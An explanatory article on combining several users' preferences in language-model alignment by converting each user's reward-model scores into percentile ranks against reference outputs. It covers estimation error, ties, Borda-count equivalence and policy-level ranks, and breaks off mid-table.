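# Percentile normalization of individual users' reward models against reference outputs

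## Why users' rewards cannot simply be added, and what a percentile rank puts in their place

Percentile normalization is a way to combine the preferences of several people who each score options on their own scale. It replaces each score with a percentile rank, which is the share of reference options that the person likes no better than the option being ranked. Similarly, a pupil at the 80th percentile on a school test has done at least as well as 80 percent of a comparison group. Here the options are mostly language model outputs, and the people are users who disagree about which outputs are good.

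### Reward models, policies and expected returns

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores an output y, such as an answer, to a prompt x. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual way of obtaining one. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better, and developers then fit scores that predict the picks. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the probability of a pick to the gap between two scores:

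Pr(y chosen over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

A gap of 1 means that the annotator picks y about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88 percent.

Most developers pool all annotators' preferences and fit one reward model for everybody. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple case where this fails. One user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and the shared model scores the two answers about equally, which satisfies neither user. The alternative is to learn a separate reward model r_i for each user i. Separate models capture the disagreement, but they give every output as many scores as there are users, and someone still has to decide which outputs the system should produce.

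A policy, such as a language model, gives a probability to each possible output. User i's expected return from a policy π, written J_i(π), is the average reward the user gets from it. For a single prompt x, this is the sum of π(y | x) · r_i(x, y) over all outputs y. Researchers model tasks with many steps as Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In these tasks, J_i(π) is the user's long-run average reward per step, or a version of it that discounts later steps.

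The sum of users' returns has a definite meaning only if all their rewards share a unit, and it is hard to see where that unit would come from. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends choosing the policy with the largest sum as the proper goal of reward learning, on the ground that widely accepted axioms justify utilitarian aggregation.

### What a user's choices leave open

Suppose a developer could watch a user choose forever, both between outputs and between lotteries over outputs ("this answer for certain, or a coin flip between those two"). Replacing the user's reward r_i with a·r_i + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, changes the return of every policy from J_i(π) to a·J_i(π) + b. This positive affine change preserves the order of the policies, so the user makes the same choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse,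 Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what different kinds of feedback reveal about a reward function. For choices between lotteries, the paper starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that the choices determine the returns only up to a positive affine change, so more data of the same kind will never distinguish r_i from 2r_i.

For one user this does no harm, since both versions have the same best policy. With two users it can decide the outcome.

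| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 4 | 1 |
| User 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |
| User 2, reward doubled | 2 | 6 |
| Total after doubling | 6 | 7 |

A policy that produces A with probability p has a total return of 4 + p in the original units, so the best policy always produces A. After the doubling, the total is 7 − p and the best policy never produces A, even though User 2's preferences have not changed. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) make this their main objection to summing rewards, and they strongly prefer methods whose result stays the same under any positive affine change.

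In a sum, only the factor a distorts the comparison between policies, because it acts as a voting weight. The constant b adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it cancels out. But b does matter under rules that compare levels between people. If the rule is to help whoever has the lowest return, adding 100 to one user's rewards is enough to exclude that user from consideration.

Economists and philosophers met this problem long before there were reward models. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that nothing in two people's utility functions gives meaning to the claim that Alice's gap between coffee and tea is twice Bob's gap between beer and vodka. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem shaped the modern theory of voting, went further and held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia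 of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes this view and adds that most specialists have since moved beyond the early negative readings of his theorem. Even if Arrow was wrong and Alice does care twice as much as Bob, her choices alone cannot establish it.

A reasonable reply is that reward models are learned from noisy comparisons, and the noise carries information about the size of reward gaps. Under Bradley–Terry, a user who picks y over an alternative 88 percent of the time has a larger reward gap between the two than a user who picks it 73 percent of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with noise of exactly this form reveal cardinal information (the size of the gaps as well as their order), but they warn that the result depends heavily on the form of the noise.

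The unit obtained in this way measures how consistently a user chooses, which is a problem. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a variant of Bradley–Terry in which each annotator has a noise factor that multiplies every score gap. If each user also has their own scores, the data can only determine the product of the noise factor and the score gaps, so a user with large fitted rewards may care a great deal or may simply choose consistently. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that choice frequencies can badly misstate how much an improvement matters. For example, a reader might reject an answer with a typo as reliably as one with a wrong drug dose. The paper also notes that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for any pair of outputs, so the frequency can't be observed.

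Another problem is that a very consistent user's choices don't determine the size of their rewards. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), Bradley–Terry scores for a fixed set of items have a well-defined best fit, up to an added constant, when the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. The comparisons of a user who never contradicts themselves don't meet this condition. Larger scores always fit such a user's choices better, so the size of the fitted rewards depends on when the developer stops training or how strongly the training penalizes large values.

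Users' rewards still cannot simply be added when they come from ratings instead of comparisons. *PEBS* (2026) reports that some annotators squeeze their scores into a narrow band of a 0–100 scale, some stretch them out, and some start from a different baseline.

### Replacing the reward with a rank

Percentile normalization gives up on finding the true unit and imposes the same one on everybody. It needs a reference distribution μ, which is a distribution over outputs to the prompt; the answers that a starting model would give are a common choice. The percentile rank of output y for user i is the probability that the user rates a random reference output no higher than y:

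F_i(x, y) = Pr(r_i(x, y′) ≤ r_i(x, y)), where y′ is a random draw from μ

If the reference consists of 100 equally likely outputs and the user likes 80 of them no better than y, the rank is 0.8. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, define the same quantity for a single reward model and train language models on it. Computing it separately for each user allows it to be used for aggregation.

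The rank depends only on which of two rewards is larger, so any strictly increasing transformation of r_i leaves every rank unchanged. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove this for their version of the measure in *InfAlign*. Such transformations include a·r_i + b with a > 0, so doubling a user's reward no longer has any effect. They also include transformations that distort the gaps between rewards, such as taking the exponential or the cube of every reward.

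Ranks also have the same distribution for every user, provided that the user's rewards are continuous over the reference, so that ties have probability zero. For any u between 0 and 1, there is a reward level v such that a share u of the reference lies at or below it. Apart from cases of probability zero, a reference output has a rank of at most u exactly when its reward is at most v, which happens with probability u. The ranks of random reference outputs are therefore uniform between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Their spread is the same whether a user's rewards are in the thousands or the hundredths.

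When outputs tie, users' ranks no longer all have the same mean and spread. Suppose a user only distinguishes acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and 90 percent of the reference is acceptable. The definition above then gives the acceptable answers a rank of 1 and the others 0.1, for a mean of 0.91. The mid-rank corrects the mean by counting each tied reference output as half below. Balashankar and colleagues define their measure this way, and Halpern and colleagues mention the same convention for voting scores. The two ranks become 0.55 and 0.05, with a mean of 1/2, but the variance is only 0.0225, against 1/12 (about 0.083) for a user without ties. In general, the variance of mid-ranks is (1 − Σp³)/12, where the p's are the shares of the reference in each group of tied outputs. A user who is indifferent among most of the reference therefore has less influence on an average, which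 seems defensible.

Min-max scaling also removes a and b by setting each user's worst option to 0 and best to 1, but two extreme options then determine the user's unit. Z-score scaling subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps, including any error in them. *DARC* (2026) applies it within each prompt, and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favors it in the form of equal variances.

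The rank is specific to a prompt, and there is evidence that it should be. Balashankar and colleagues took ten random prompts from a helpfulness dataset, scored 100 answers to each with one reward model, and plotted the scores against their ranks. The relation between score and rank differed from prompt to prompt. Raw rewards are thus hard to compare across prompts even when they come from one model, let alone from different users' models.

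If A and B are equally likely in the reference, the mid-ranks for the two users in the table are 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B from user 1, and 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B from user 2. A and B therefore tie, with or without the doubling. A richer reference could break the tie, for example if it included several outputs that user 1 ranks between A and B but user 2 does not.

### Ranking outputs or ranking policies

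"Percentile ranking" can mean two different procedures, which can give different results. The first ranks single outputs, as above, and scores a policy by the average rank of its outputs. The second ranks whole policies. It computes each policy's expected return for the user, then finds the share of a reference distribution over policies that does no better.

Alamdari and colleagues use the second. They represent each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible visit frequencies form a convex set called the occupancy polytope. A policy's rank for user i is the share of the polytope's volume in which the user's return is no higher than J_i(π), the user's return under that policy. This compares the policy with one drawn uniformly from the polytope.

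Average percentile rank can miss a user's preference between two policies that expected reward captures. If a user gives three equally likely reference outputs rewards of 0, 6 and 10, their mid-ranks are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Suppose one policy always produces the middle output and another produces the worst or the best with equal probability. The user prefers the first policy because its expected reward is 6, while the second's is 5. But both have an average output rank of 1/2, since (1/6 + 5/6)/2 = 1/2.

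If the middle reward drops from 6 to 4, the user now prefers the coin flip, since 5 is more than 4. The three outputs keep the same order and the same ranks. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that when outcomes are random, their order alone is not enough to find the best policy.

Policy ranks do reflect the change. With one prompt and three outputs, the policies form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always produces the same output. The share of the triangle's area where the return is below a given level has a simple formula.

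| Middle reward | Policy | Expected reward | Average output rank | Policy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | always the middle output | 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | coin flip, worst or best | 5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 4 | always the middle output | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | coin flip, worst or best | 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Policy ranks are computed from expected returns, so they follow the user's own preferences between policies, but they are guaranteed to stay the same only under positive affine changes to the rewards. Cubing the rewards, for example, would change the expected returns and therefore the ranks. The choice between the two procedures depends largely on how far one trusts the sizes of the gaps between rewards in a fitted model. Policy ranks keep information that output ranks discard, which is useful if the gaps are sound and only the unit is arbitrary. But if training has distorted the gaps while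 preserving the order, the distortion affects policy ranks and not output ranks.

When there are many outputs, unlike in the triangle, a policy can have a high policy rank even if its expected reward is only slightly above average. A policy drawn uniformly from all mixtures of k outputs spreads its probability widely, so its expected reward is usually close to the average of the k rewards. Across such policies, the standard deviation of expected reward is that of the k rewards divided by √(k + 1). With 1,000 outputs, a policy whose expected reward exceeds the average by a tenth of a standard deviation of the rewards has a policy rank of about 0.999. A guaranteed minimum for policy ranks therefore does not carry over to average output ranks.

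The designer of such a system must first choose the reference, and a different reference can produce a different winning policy. The next step is to estimate the ranks. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which works with a single reward, draws M outputs per prompt from a reference model once and stores their rewards. Its ranks therefore move in steps of 1/M and carry some sampling error. The designer then needs a rule for turning the users' ranks into one policy, such as taking the highest average, taking the highest minimum, or giving a veto to groups that would lose badly. The last step is to check whether the winning policy still wins with a fresh sample and a different reference, and whether users who see it beside an alternative prefer it as often as their ranks predict.

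## Estimating percentile ranks from reference samples

A user's percentile rank for an output depends on every output the reference distribution could produce. A language model can produce too many to list, so the developer has to estimate the rank from a sample.

### Counting reference outputs

For each prompt x, the developer draws m outputs from the reference distribution and scores all of them with each user's reward model. To rank a candidate output y for user i, the developer scores y with the same model and counts how many of the m rewards are lower and how many are equal:

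F̂_i(x, y) = (number lower + ½ · number equal) / m

The hat marks an estimate. Suppose the ten reference rewards for a user are −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2, 1.7, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 3.1, and the candidate's reward is 2.0. Six rewards are lower and three are equal, so the mid-rank is (6 + 1.5)/10 = 0.75. Matrenok and colleagues count ties in full, which would give 0.9. Different outputs rarely tie because reward models produce fine-grained numbers. But a language model often produces the same output more than once on prompts with short answers, and identical outputs always tie. If the candidate is one of the m outputs, the developer should leave it out of the count because it would tie with itself.

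The same reference outputs can be used for all users. With 1,000 reference outputs and 100 users, each prompt requires 1,000 generations and 100,000 scores. Ranking a new candidate then takes only one score per user and a lookup in that user's sorted reference scores. Sharing the outputs also prevents a user's ranks from being higher because that user got a weaker reference set.

Sampling error can't reverse a user's order between two candidates. If the user's reward model scores y above y′, at least as many reference rewards lie below the score of y as below the score of y′. Sampling error can still distort the distance between the two ranks, which matters when averaging several users' ranks.

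### Why every prompt needs its own sample

Ranking each candidate against reference outputs for the same prompt makes its rank independent of any constant added to all of that prompt's rewards. These constants are arbitrary because the Bradley–Terry model only uses reward differences between answers to the same prompt. A reward model that adds 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt therefore fits the comparisons equally well. Pooling the reference outputs of all prompts and ranking every candidate against the pool would take less computation, but the ranks would depend on these constants.

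Pooling can also bring back the unequal weights that ranks are meant to remove. Suppose user 1's rewards run from 0 to 1 on a cooking question and from 10 to 11 on a legal question, while user 2's run from 0 to 1 on both. If each question supplies half of the pool, user 1's ranks for the cooking answers all lie between 0 and 0.5, while user 2's lie between 0 and 1. User 2 then has about twice as much influence on which cooking answer wins.

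Ranking within prompts requires a separate reference sample for each prompt. This is manageable for a fixed set of training or test prompts, but a deployed system that continually receives new prompts would have to draw m extra outputs for each one or learn to predict the ranks.

### How many reference outputs are enough

A candidate's estimated percentile rank is the fraction of m independent reference outputs that score at or below it. If the candidate's true rank is F, the standard error of this estimate is √(F(1 − F)/m), as Matrenok and colleagues also derive. With 100 reference outputs, the error is largest at a rank of 0.5, where it is 0.05, and falls to 0.03 at a rank of 0.9.

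This formula is too optimistic for a developer who ranks many candidates and picks the one with the best estimate, because the winner is more likely than others to have benefited from a lucky error. A safer bound covers all candidates at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the largest error anywhere on a user's estimated curve:

Pr(largest error > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²)

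Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated rank for this user and prompt is within

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

of the true one. The same bound holds for mid-ranks, since a mid-rank is the average of two points that the inequality covers. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε = √(3.69/2,000) ≈ 0.043. To cover 100 users at once, the developer divides δ by 100, so that the chances of a failure add up to no more than 0.05. The bound then rises to √(8.29/2,000) ≈ 0.064.

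| Reference outputs (m) | Standard error of one rank at 0.5 | 95% bound, one user | 95% bound, 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.136 | 0.204 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

Adding users increases the error bound only slightly, because their number enters it only through a logarithm. For 100 users and 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 reference outputs per prompt, the bound is 0.087. Halving the bound takes four times as many outputs. The bound doesn't account for errors in the reward models. If a model has learned a user's preferences wrongly, a larger sample makes the estimated rank more precise but doesn't correct the preferences.

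The number of reference outputs a developer needs depends on how the ranks will be used. With m reference outputs, the average of the users' ranks for one output has a standard error of at most 0.5/√m, regardless of the number of users. The error is smaller when users' tastes differ, because their individual errors partly cancel. The lowest rank among the users is much more sensitive to sampling noise. Suppose 100 users with unrelated tastes all have a true rank of 0.5 for some output. The lowest of their estimated ranks will average about 0.23 with 20 reference outputs and about 0.46 with 1,000. With only 20, noise would mostly determine the result of a rule that protects the worst-off user.

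Training can work with far smaller samples than one would expect from the table. Matrenok and colleagues trained language models on the ranks from a single reward model, using between 1 and 20 reference outputs per prompt. For their main results, they used one reference output per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback, two datasets of chat prompts. With one reference output, the estimated rank can only be 0 or 1. Even so, the Llama model trained this way on Magpie-Air reached a length-adjusted win rate of 50.6 percent on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 46.3 to 49.2 percent for three other training methods.

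To test the effect of small samples, they varied the number of reference outputs while keeping the model and dataset the same. When the training answers came from the reference model itself, the final reward rose steadily as they added reference outputs. When the answers came from a stronger model, one or three reference outputs worked almost as well as larger samples. They attribute this to the stronger model's answers falling in the sparse upper tail of the reference distribution, where additional outputs add little precision.

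Training probably works with such crude ranks because they are right on average. With a single reference output, 80 percent of samples give an answer with a true rank of 0.8 an estimate of 1, and the rest give it 0. Training on many prompts can average out this noise. A developer choosing one output for one prompt can't average over prompts, so these results are weak evidence that a handful of reference outputs would be enough for aggregation.

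### The ceiling at the top of the sample

An output that beats all m reference outputs gets a rank of 1, however much better it is. This happens often when the candidates are good. Suppose a developer generates N answers with the reference model and keeps the one that the user's reward model scores highest. That answer beats all m reference outputs with probability N/(N + m), because the best of the N + m outputs is equally likely to be any of them. With N = 100, the probability is 83 percent for 20 reference outputs and 9 percent for 1,000.

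When the estimate from m reference outputs is 1, the true rank is at least 0.05^(1/m), or roughly 1 − 3/m, with 95 percent confidence. This lower bound is 0.86 for 20 reference outputs and 0.997 for 1,000.

When ranks are averaged across users, a user who gives two outputs the maximum rank has no effect on which one has the higher average. Suppose user 1 finds y much better than y′, but both beat every output in the reference sample and so get the same maximum rank. User 2 slightly prefers y′, ranking it at 0.51 and y at 0.50. The average rank is then higher for y′.

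A larger sample cannot distinguish between outputs that are better than anything the reference model produces, because they all have a true rank of 1. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that ranks become less informative once the trained model is far better than the reference. They suggest training in several rounds and replacing the reference with the latest model after each round. With many users, changing the reference can also change whose preferences prevail, so this remedy is riskier than it is with a single reward model.

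### Fitting a curve to random policies

Fitting a smooth curve to the sample also avoids the ceiling, and Alamdari and colleagues do this for policy ranks. Computing an exact rank would require the volume of a slice of the occupancy polytope. The paper's theoretical results rely on algorithms that approximate such volumes, but its experiments use sampling. For each simulated problem, which had 243 states, 6 actions and up to 10 users, they drew 500,000 random policies and computed every user's expected return from each. They then fitted a generalized logistic function, a flexible S-shaped curve, to each user's returns. Sampling took the most computation, up to two hours per problem on 20 parallel processes, whereas each voting rule ran in under ten minutes.

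If policies are uniformly distributed over the polytope, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about volumes of convex bodies, implies that the density of a user's expected return has a single peak. The share of policies below a given return therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which steepens up to the peak and flattens after it. A smooth curve is also easy to invert, which helps in finding the return a user needs to reach a given percentile.

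With 500,000 draws, sampling error is negligible, with a 95 percent bound of about 0.002 for one user. But this bound applies to the raw counts, not to the fitted logistic curve, which may have the wrong S-shape. The risk is greatest at the top because, when there are many states and actions, most random policies have returns close to the average, so an optimized policy can easily outperform all 500,000. Its rank then depends entirely on how the logistic curve continues beyond the data.

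The sample also has to be uniform over the polytope, and choosing random action probabilities in each state does not generally achieve this.

### Percentiles from human ratings

Percentiles can also come directly from people's ratings, without a reward model for each person. For *ReasonEdit*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 113,898 texts in which AI models assessed edited images. Five trained annotators rated every text from 1 to 5 for logic, accuracy and usefulness. To get one score per text for each quality, the researchers discarded the ratings of one annotator who gave high scores to nearly everything, then converted the other four annotators' ratings in three steps.

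The method first calculates P(x), the share of an annotator's ratings that are at or below x, and replaces each rating x with the midpoint between P(x − 1) and P(x), which is its mid-rank. It then averages the midpoints over the annotators and applies the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.975 into 1.96, to get a target that suits regression.

Consider a lenient and a strict annotator:

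| Rating | Lenient: share of ratings | Lenient: percentile | Strict: share of ratings | Strict: percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.025 | 30% | 0.150 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.100 | 30% | 0.450 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.250 | 20% | 0.700 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.550 | 15% | 0.875 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.875 | 5% | 0.975 |

A text with a 4 from the lenient annotator and a 3 from the strict one has an average percentile of 0.625 and a final score of 0.32. If the ratings are swapped, the average percentile falls to 0.5625 and the final score to 0.16, although the average rating is still 3.5. The last step never changes the order of the texts, because it comes after the averaging and is strictly increasing.

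Unlike the procedure for reward models, this one pools all the items an annotator rated. Pooling is reasonable here because the purpose is to compare texts about different images, and the same four people rated every text, so each annotator's percentiles refer to the same set.

Chen and colleagues describe their method as only "slightly superior" to raw scores and z-scores in tests that leave out one annotator at a time. Kendall's W, a measure of how similarly the annotators ranked the texts, was between 0.69 and 0.80. For four annotators, this corresponds to an average rank correlation between pairs of about 0.59 to 0.73. Agreement on the ratings themselves was almost as high, at 0.56 to 0.69. The annotators were trained experts who apparently used the scale in similar ways, which left little for percentiles to correct, but ordinary users may well differ more.

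Discarding the fifth annotator makes sense when the aim is to measure quality. It would be harder to defend if the annotators were users the system is supposed to serve, because a user who is happy with almost everything still has a claim to be counted.

### Users with few ratings

Most users will rate far fewer items than these annotators did. An item's percentile among six ratings has a standard error of up to 0.20, even if the six are a random sample of what the user might have seen, which they usually aren't. If one user sees six excellent answers and another sees six poor ones, their favorites get the same percentile, although the first user's favorite is far better by both users' standards.

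Reward models solve the second problem. Once the developer has a model for each user, every model can score the same reference outputs, so the sample size no longer depends on how many outputs each user has rated. But a model based on six ratings may be badly wrong, and adding more reference outputs won't reveal the error.

*PEBS* deals with scarce ratings by borrowing information from other users. It starts with one reward model for everybody and gives each user j a straight line that converts its output into that user's rating scale:

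rating = α_j · r(x, y) + β_j + noise

The slope α_j captures how widely the user spreads their ratings, and β_j captures their baseline. With few ratings, the best-fitting line for a user is unreliable, so the method moves its slope and baseline toward the population average. For the slope, the user's own estimate gets the weight

ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

where τ² is the variance of true slopes between users and V_j is the sampling variance of this user's estimate. The baseline has a weight of the same form. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that participants from 75 countries had with language models and rated from 0 to 100, V_j is about four times τ² for the users with the least informative data. Their own slopes get a weight of only 0.2.

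The main test covered 1,394 PRISM users with 6 to 144 ratings each. It measured the root mean squared error in predicting ratings held out from fitting.

| Method | Error in rating points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for all users | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each user | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, moved toward the average | 23.33 |

The full method reduces the error by 8.58 percent compared with using one line for everyone. Most of the reduction comes from using separate lines, and moving them toward the average adds a little more. The reduction was 9.66 percent on PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful responses were. It fell to 5.88 percent on PRISM when the test ratings came from conversations not used for fitting, which is closer to how a deployed system would use the method.

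Borrowing helps most when data are scarce. The method beat the common line with 5 or more ratings per user, while separate lines without the adjustment needed 20 to match the common line. At around 3 ratings, the method did worse than the common line. It also increased the error for 28.1 percent of users, and the paper warns that people from underrepresented groups could be disadvantaged if they tend to give fewer ratings. On MultiPref, where annotators used a five-point preference scale, the gain was only 0.47 percent, compared with a forecast of about 18 percent.

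Most of the improvement in these results doesn't help with aggregation. Adjusting only the baselines reduced the error on PRISM by 7.46 percent, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74 percent. The baselines cancel out when policies are compared by their summed rewards, so adjusting them doesn't change which policy has the largest sum.

The method doesn't change percentile ranks, because a line with a positive slope preserves the order of outputs. In *PEBS*, the accuracy in predicting which of two outputs a user prefers was the same, 68.34 percent, with the common line and the adjusted ones. Since all users share one underlying reward model, they would also have identical percentile ranks, except for one of the 1,394 users, whose slope was slightly negative. *PEBS* corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale, but capturing disagreement about which output is better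 requires reward models that can order outputs differently for different users.

The weighting idea could still be useful for ranks. A developer could replace a new user's estimated rank with ω · F̂_i + (1 − ω) · F̄, where F̄ is the average rank among established users and ω grows with the number of ratings. This would stop a handful of ratings from producing extreme ranks. It would also treat new users as typical until they had given enough ratings to show otherwise, which is a drawback if people with unusual preferences also rate least.

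## Averaging percentiles across users, and training a model on the average

Once a developer has every user's percentile rank for an output, the simplest way to combine the ranks is to take their mean. With n users, the average percentile of output y for prompt x is

A(x, y) = [F_1(x, y) + … + F_n(x, y)] / n

### A win rate and a Borda count

User i's mid-rank for y is the probability that this user prefers y to a random reference output, with a tie counting as half. Averaging over the users has the same effect as picking one of them at random, so

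A(x, y) = Pr(a random user prefers y to a random reference output)

If an output has an average percentile of 0.7, a randomly chosen user's reward model scores it above a randomly chosen reference output 70 percent of the time. If the reference outputs come from the model before training, the average percentile is the output's win rate against that model in the user population.

The average percentile is also a form of the Borda count, a classical voting rule in which each voter gives m − 1 points to their favorite of m options, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. Suppose the reference consists of the same m options, all equally likely. An option that gets s points from a user ranks above s of the options and ties with itself, so its mid-rank is (s + ½)/m. The option with the most Borda points therefore has the highest average percentile.

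For example, suppose three users rank A above B above C, and two users rank B above C above A:

| Output | Borda points | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 (tie) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 7 | 0.4 | 0.5 (tie) | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| C | 2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 (tie) | 0.30 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other outputs, but B has the highest average percentile because all five users prefer it to C.

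A policy's average percentile is the mean over its outputs, so no mixture of outputs can beat the best single output. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to this property in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. If 51 percent of users prefer A and 49 percent prefer B, the average percentiles are 0.505 and 0.495, and the best policy always produces A. The minority never gets the output it prefers, and a small shift in opinion would make the best policy always produce B.

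### Pooled reward models follow the same rule

A developer can get the same ordering without a separate reward model for each user. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to all users' comparisons orders outputs by Borda count.

The result follows from the condition for the best fit. Let p(y, y′) be the share of comparisons between y and y′ that y wins, and let σ(z) be the Bradley–Terry win probability for a reward gap of z. Setting the derivative of the fitting loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

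Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + c · r(y) = Σ p(y, y′)

where both sums run over all outputs y′, including y itself with a value of ½. The term c · r(y), with c > 0, comes from a penalty on large rewards. The right side is the Borda count of y times the number of outputs. The left side is a strictly increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every output. An output with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher fitted reward.

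The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can assign any value to any output. It also weights each user in proportion to the number of comparisons they supply.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result in a small simulation in which each output was a number a between 0 and 1. For outputs below 0.8, the reward was always a. For the rest, it was 2a or 0 with equal probability, as if there were two equally common types of user. The mean reward is therefore a for every output, and is highest at a = 1. The average percentile rises to 0.9 just below a = 0.8, then drops to 0.45 and rises only to 0.55 at a = 1. The fitted reward model closely followed the Borda count rather than the mean reward.

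The same ordering appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that with enough data, DPO raises the probabilities of outputs in the order of their Borda counts. Here the reference distribution is the one that produced the outputs in the comparison data.

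Separate reward models are still useful because a pooled model gives the order of the average percentiles but not their values, and it doesn't show how any particular user ranks an output. A developer who wants to guarantee each user a minimum percentile needs the individual ranks.

Pooled comparisons also reflect the noise in users' choices. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three outputs. Type A's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and type B's are 3, 9 and 4. If each type's percentile ranks come directly from its rewards, all three outputs have an average percentile of 0.5. If users instead choose according to Bradley–Terry, the first output has a Borda count of 0.524 and the second 0.507. Halving every reward gap in the formula makes the choices noisier and changes these counts to 0.513 and 0.523, reversing the order although the users' rewards are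 the same.

Shirali and colleagues regard this as a defect of the Borda count and argue for the average reward instead. They prove that a rule combining users' rewards for one output into a single score must be a weighted sum plus a constant if it is to give the same ordering for every set of rewards consistent with the choice data. But their proof assumes that the form of the noise is known, which gives rewards a unit they otherwise lack. The result also doesn't cover percentile ranks, because an output's rank depends on the rewards of other outputs too. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the Borda count.

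Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without such an assumption about noise, no method can always recover the order of average rewards from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. But they also show that both rules give the same order if users' deviations from the average reward are independent and identically distributed across outputs and the distribution meets a mild condition.

Another weakness of the Borda count is that users can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the five-user example, the three users who favor A could claim to rank B last. A would then win with 6 points, against 5 for C and 4 for B. Alamdari and colleagues argue that manipulation is harder when the developer infers rewards from behavior, because a user would have to act in a way that produces a favorable reward model.

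### How much a small gain counts

A gain of 0.1 in a user's reward adds the same amount to a sum of raw rewards whatever the starting reward, but its effect on an average percentile depends on how many reference outputs have rewards for that user that fall between the old and new values.

Let G_i(v) be the share of the reference distribution with a reward of at most v for user i, and let g_i(v) be its derivative, the density of reference outputs at that reward. User i's rank for y is G_i(r_i(x, y)). If a change to the output raises this user's reward from v to v + δ, where δ is small, the average percentile rises by about

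g_i(v) · δ / n

The density therefore acts as the user's weight.

Suppose a user's rewards for the reference outputs follow a normal distribution. A gain of a tenth of a standard deviation then has the following effect on that user's rank:

| Starting reward, in standard deviations from the mean | Starting percentile | Approximate gain in percentile points |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 16 | 2.4 |
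| 0 | 50 | 4.0 |
| +1 | 84 | 2.4 |
| +2 | 98 | 0.5 |

A small gain for a user in the middle counts about seven times as much as the same gain for a user two standard deviations above or below it. Very dissatisfied users therefore get as little weight as very satisfied ones, so maximizing the average does not protect the dissatisfied users. For example, raising one user from −2 to −1 standard deviations adds 14 percentile points, while raising another from −0.5 to +0.5 adds 38.

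### Averaging the ranks of whole policies

Alamdari and colleagues apply the Borda count to whole policies instead of single outputs. Their rule chooses the policy π that maximizes

F_1(J_1(π)) + … + F_n(J_n(π))

where F_i converts user i's expected return J_i(π) into a policy rank. The expected returns are linear in the visit frequencies, so maximizing their sum is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is large. The percentile curves make the problem harder because they are S-shaped: each is convex up to the most common return and concave above it.

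A small example shows why this matters. Suppose there is one prompt and three outputs. User 1 gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, user 2 does the reverse, and both give C the same reward c. The most common return among random policies is then c for both users. The sums of their policy ranks are:

| Reward of C | Always A | Coin flip between A and B | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
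| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.20 |

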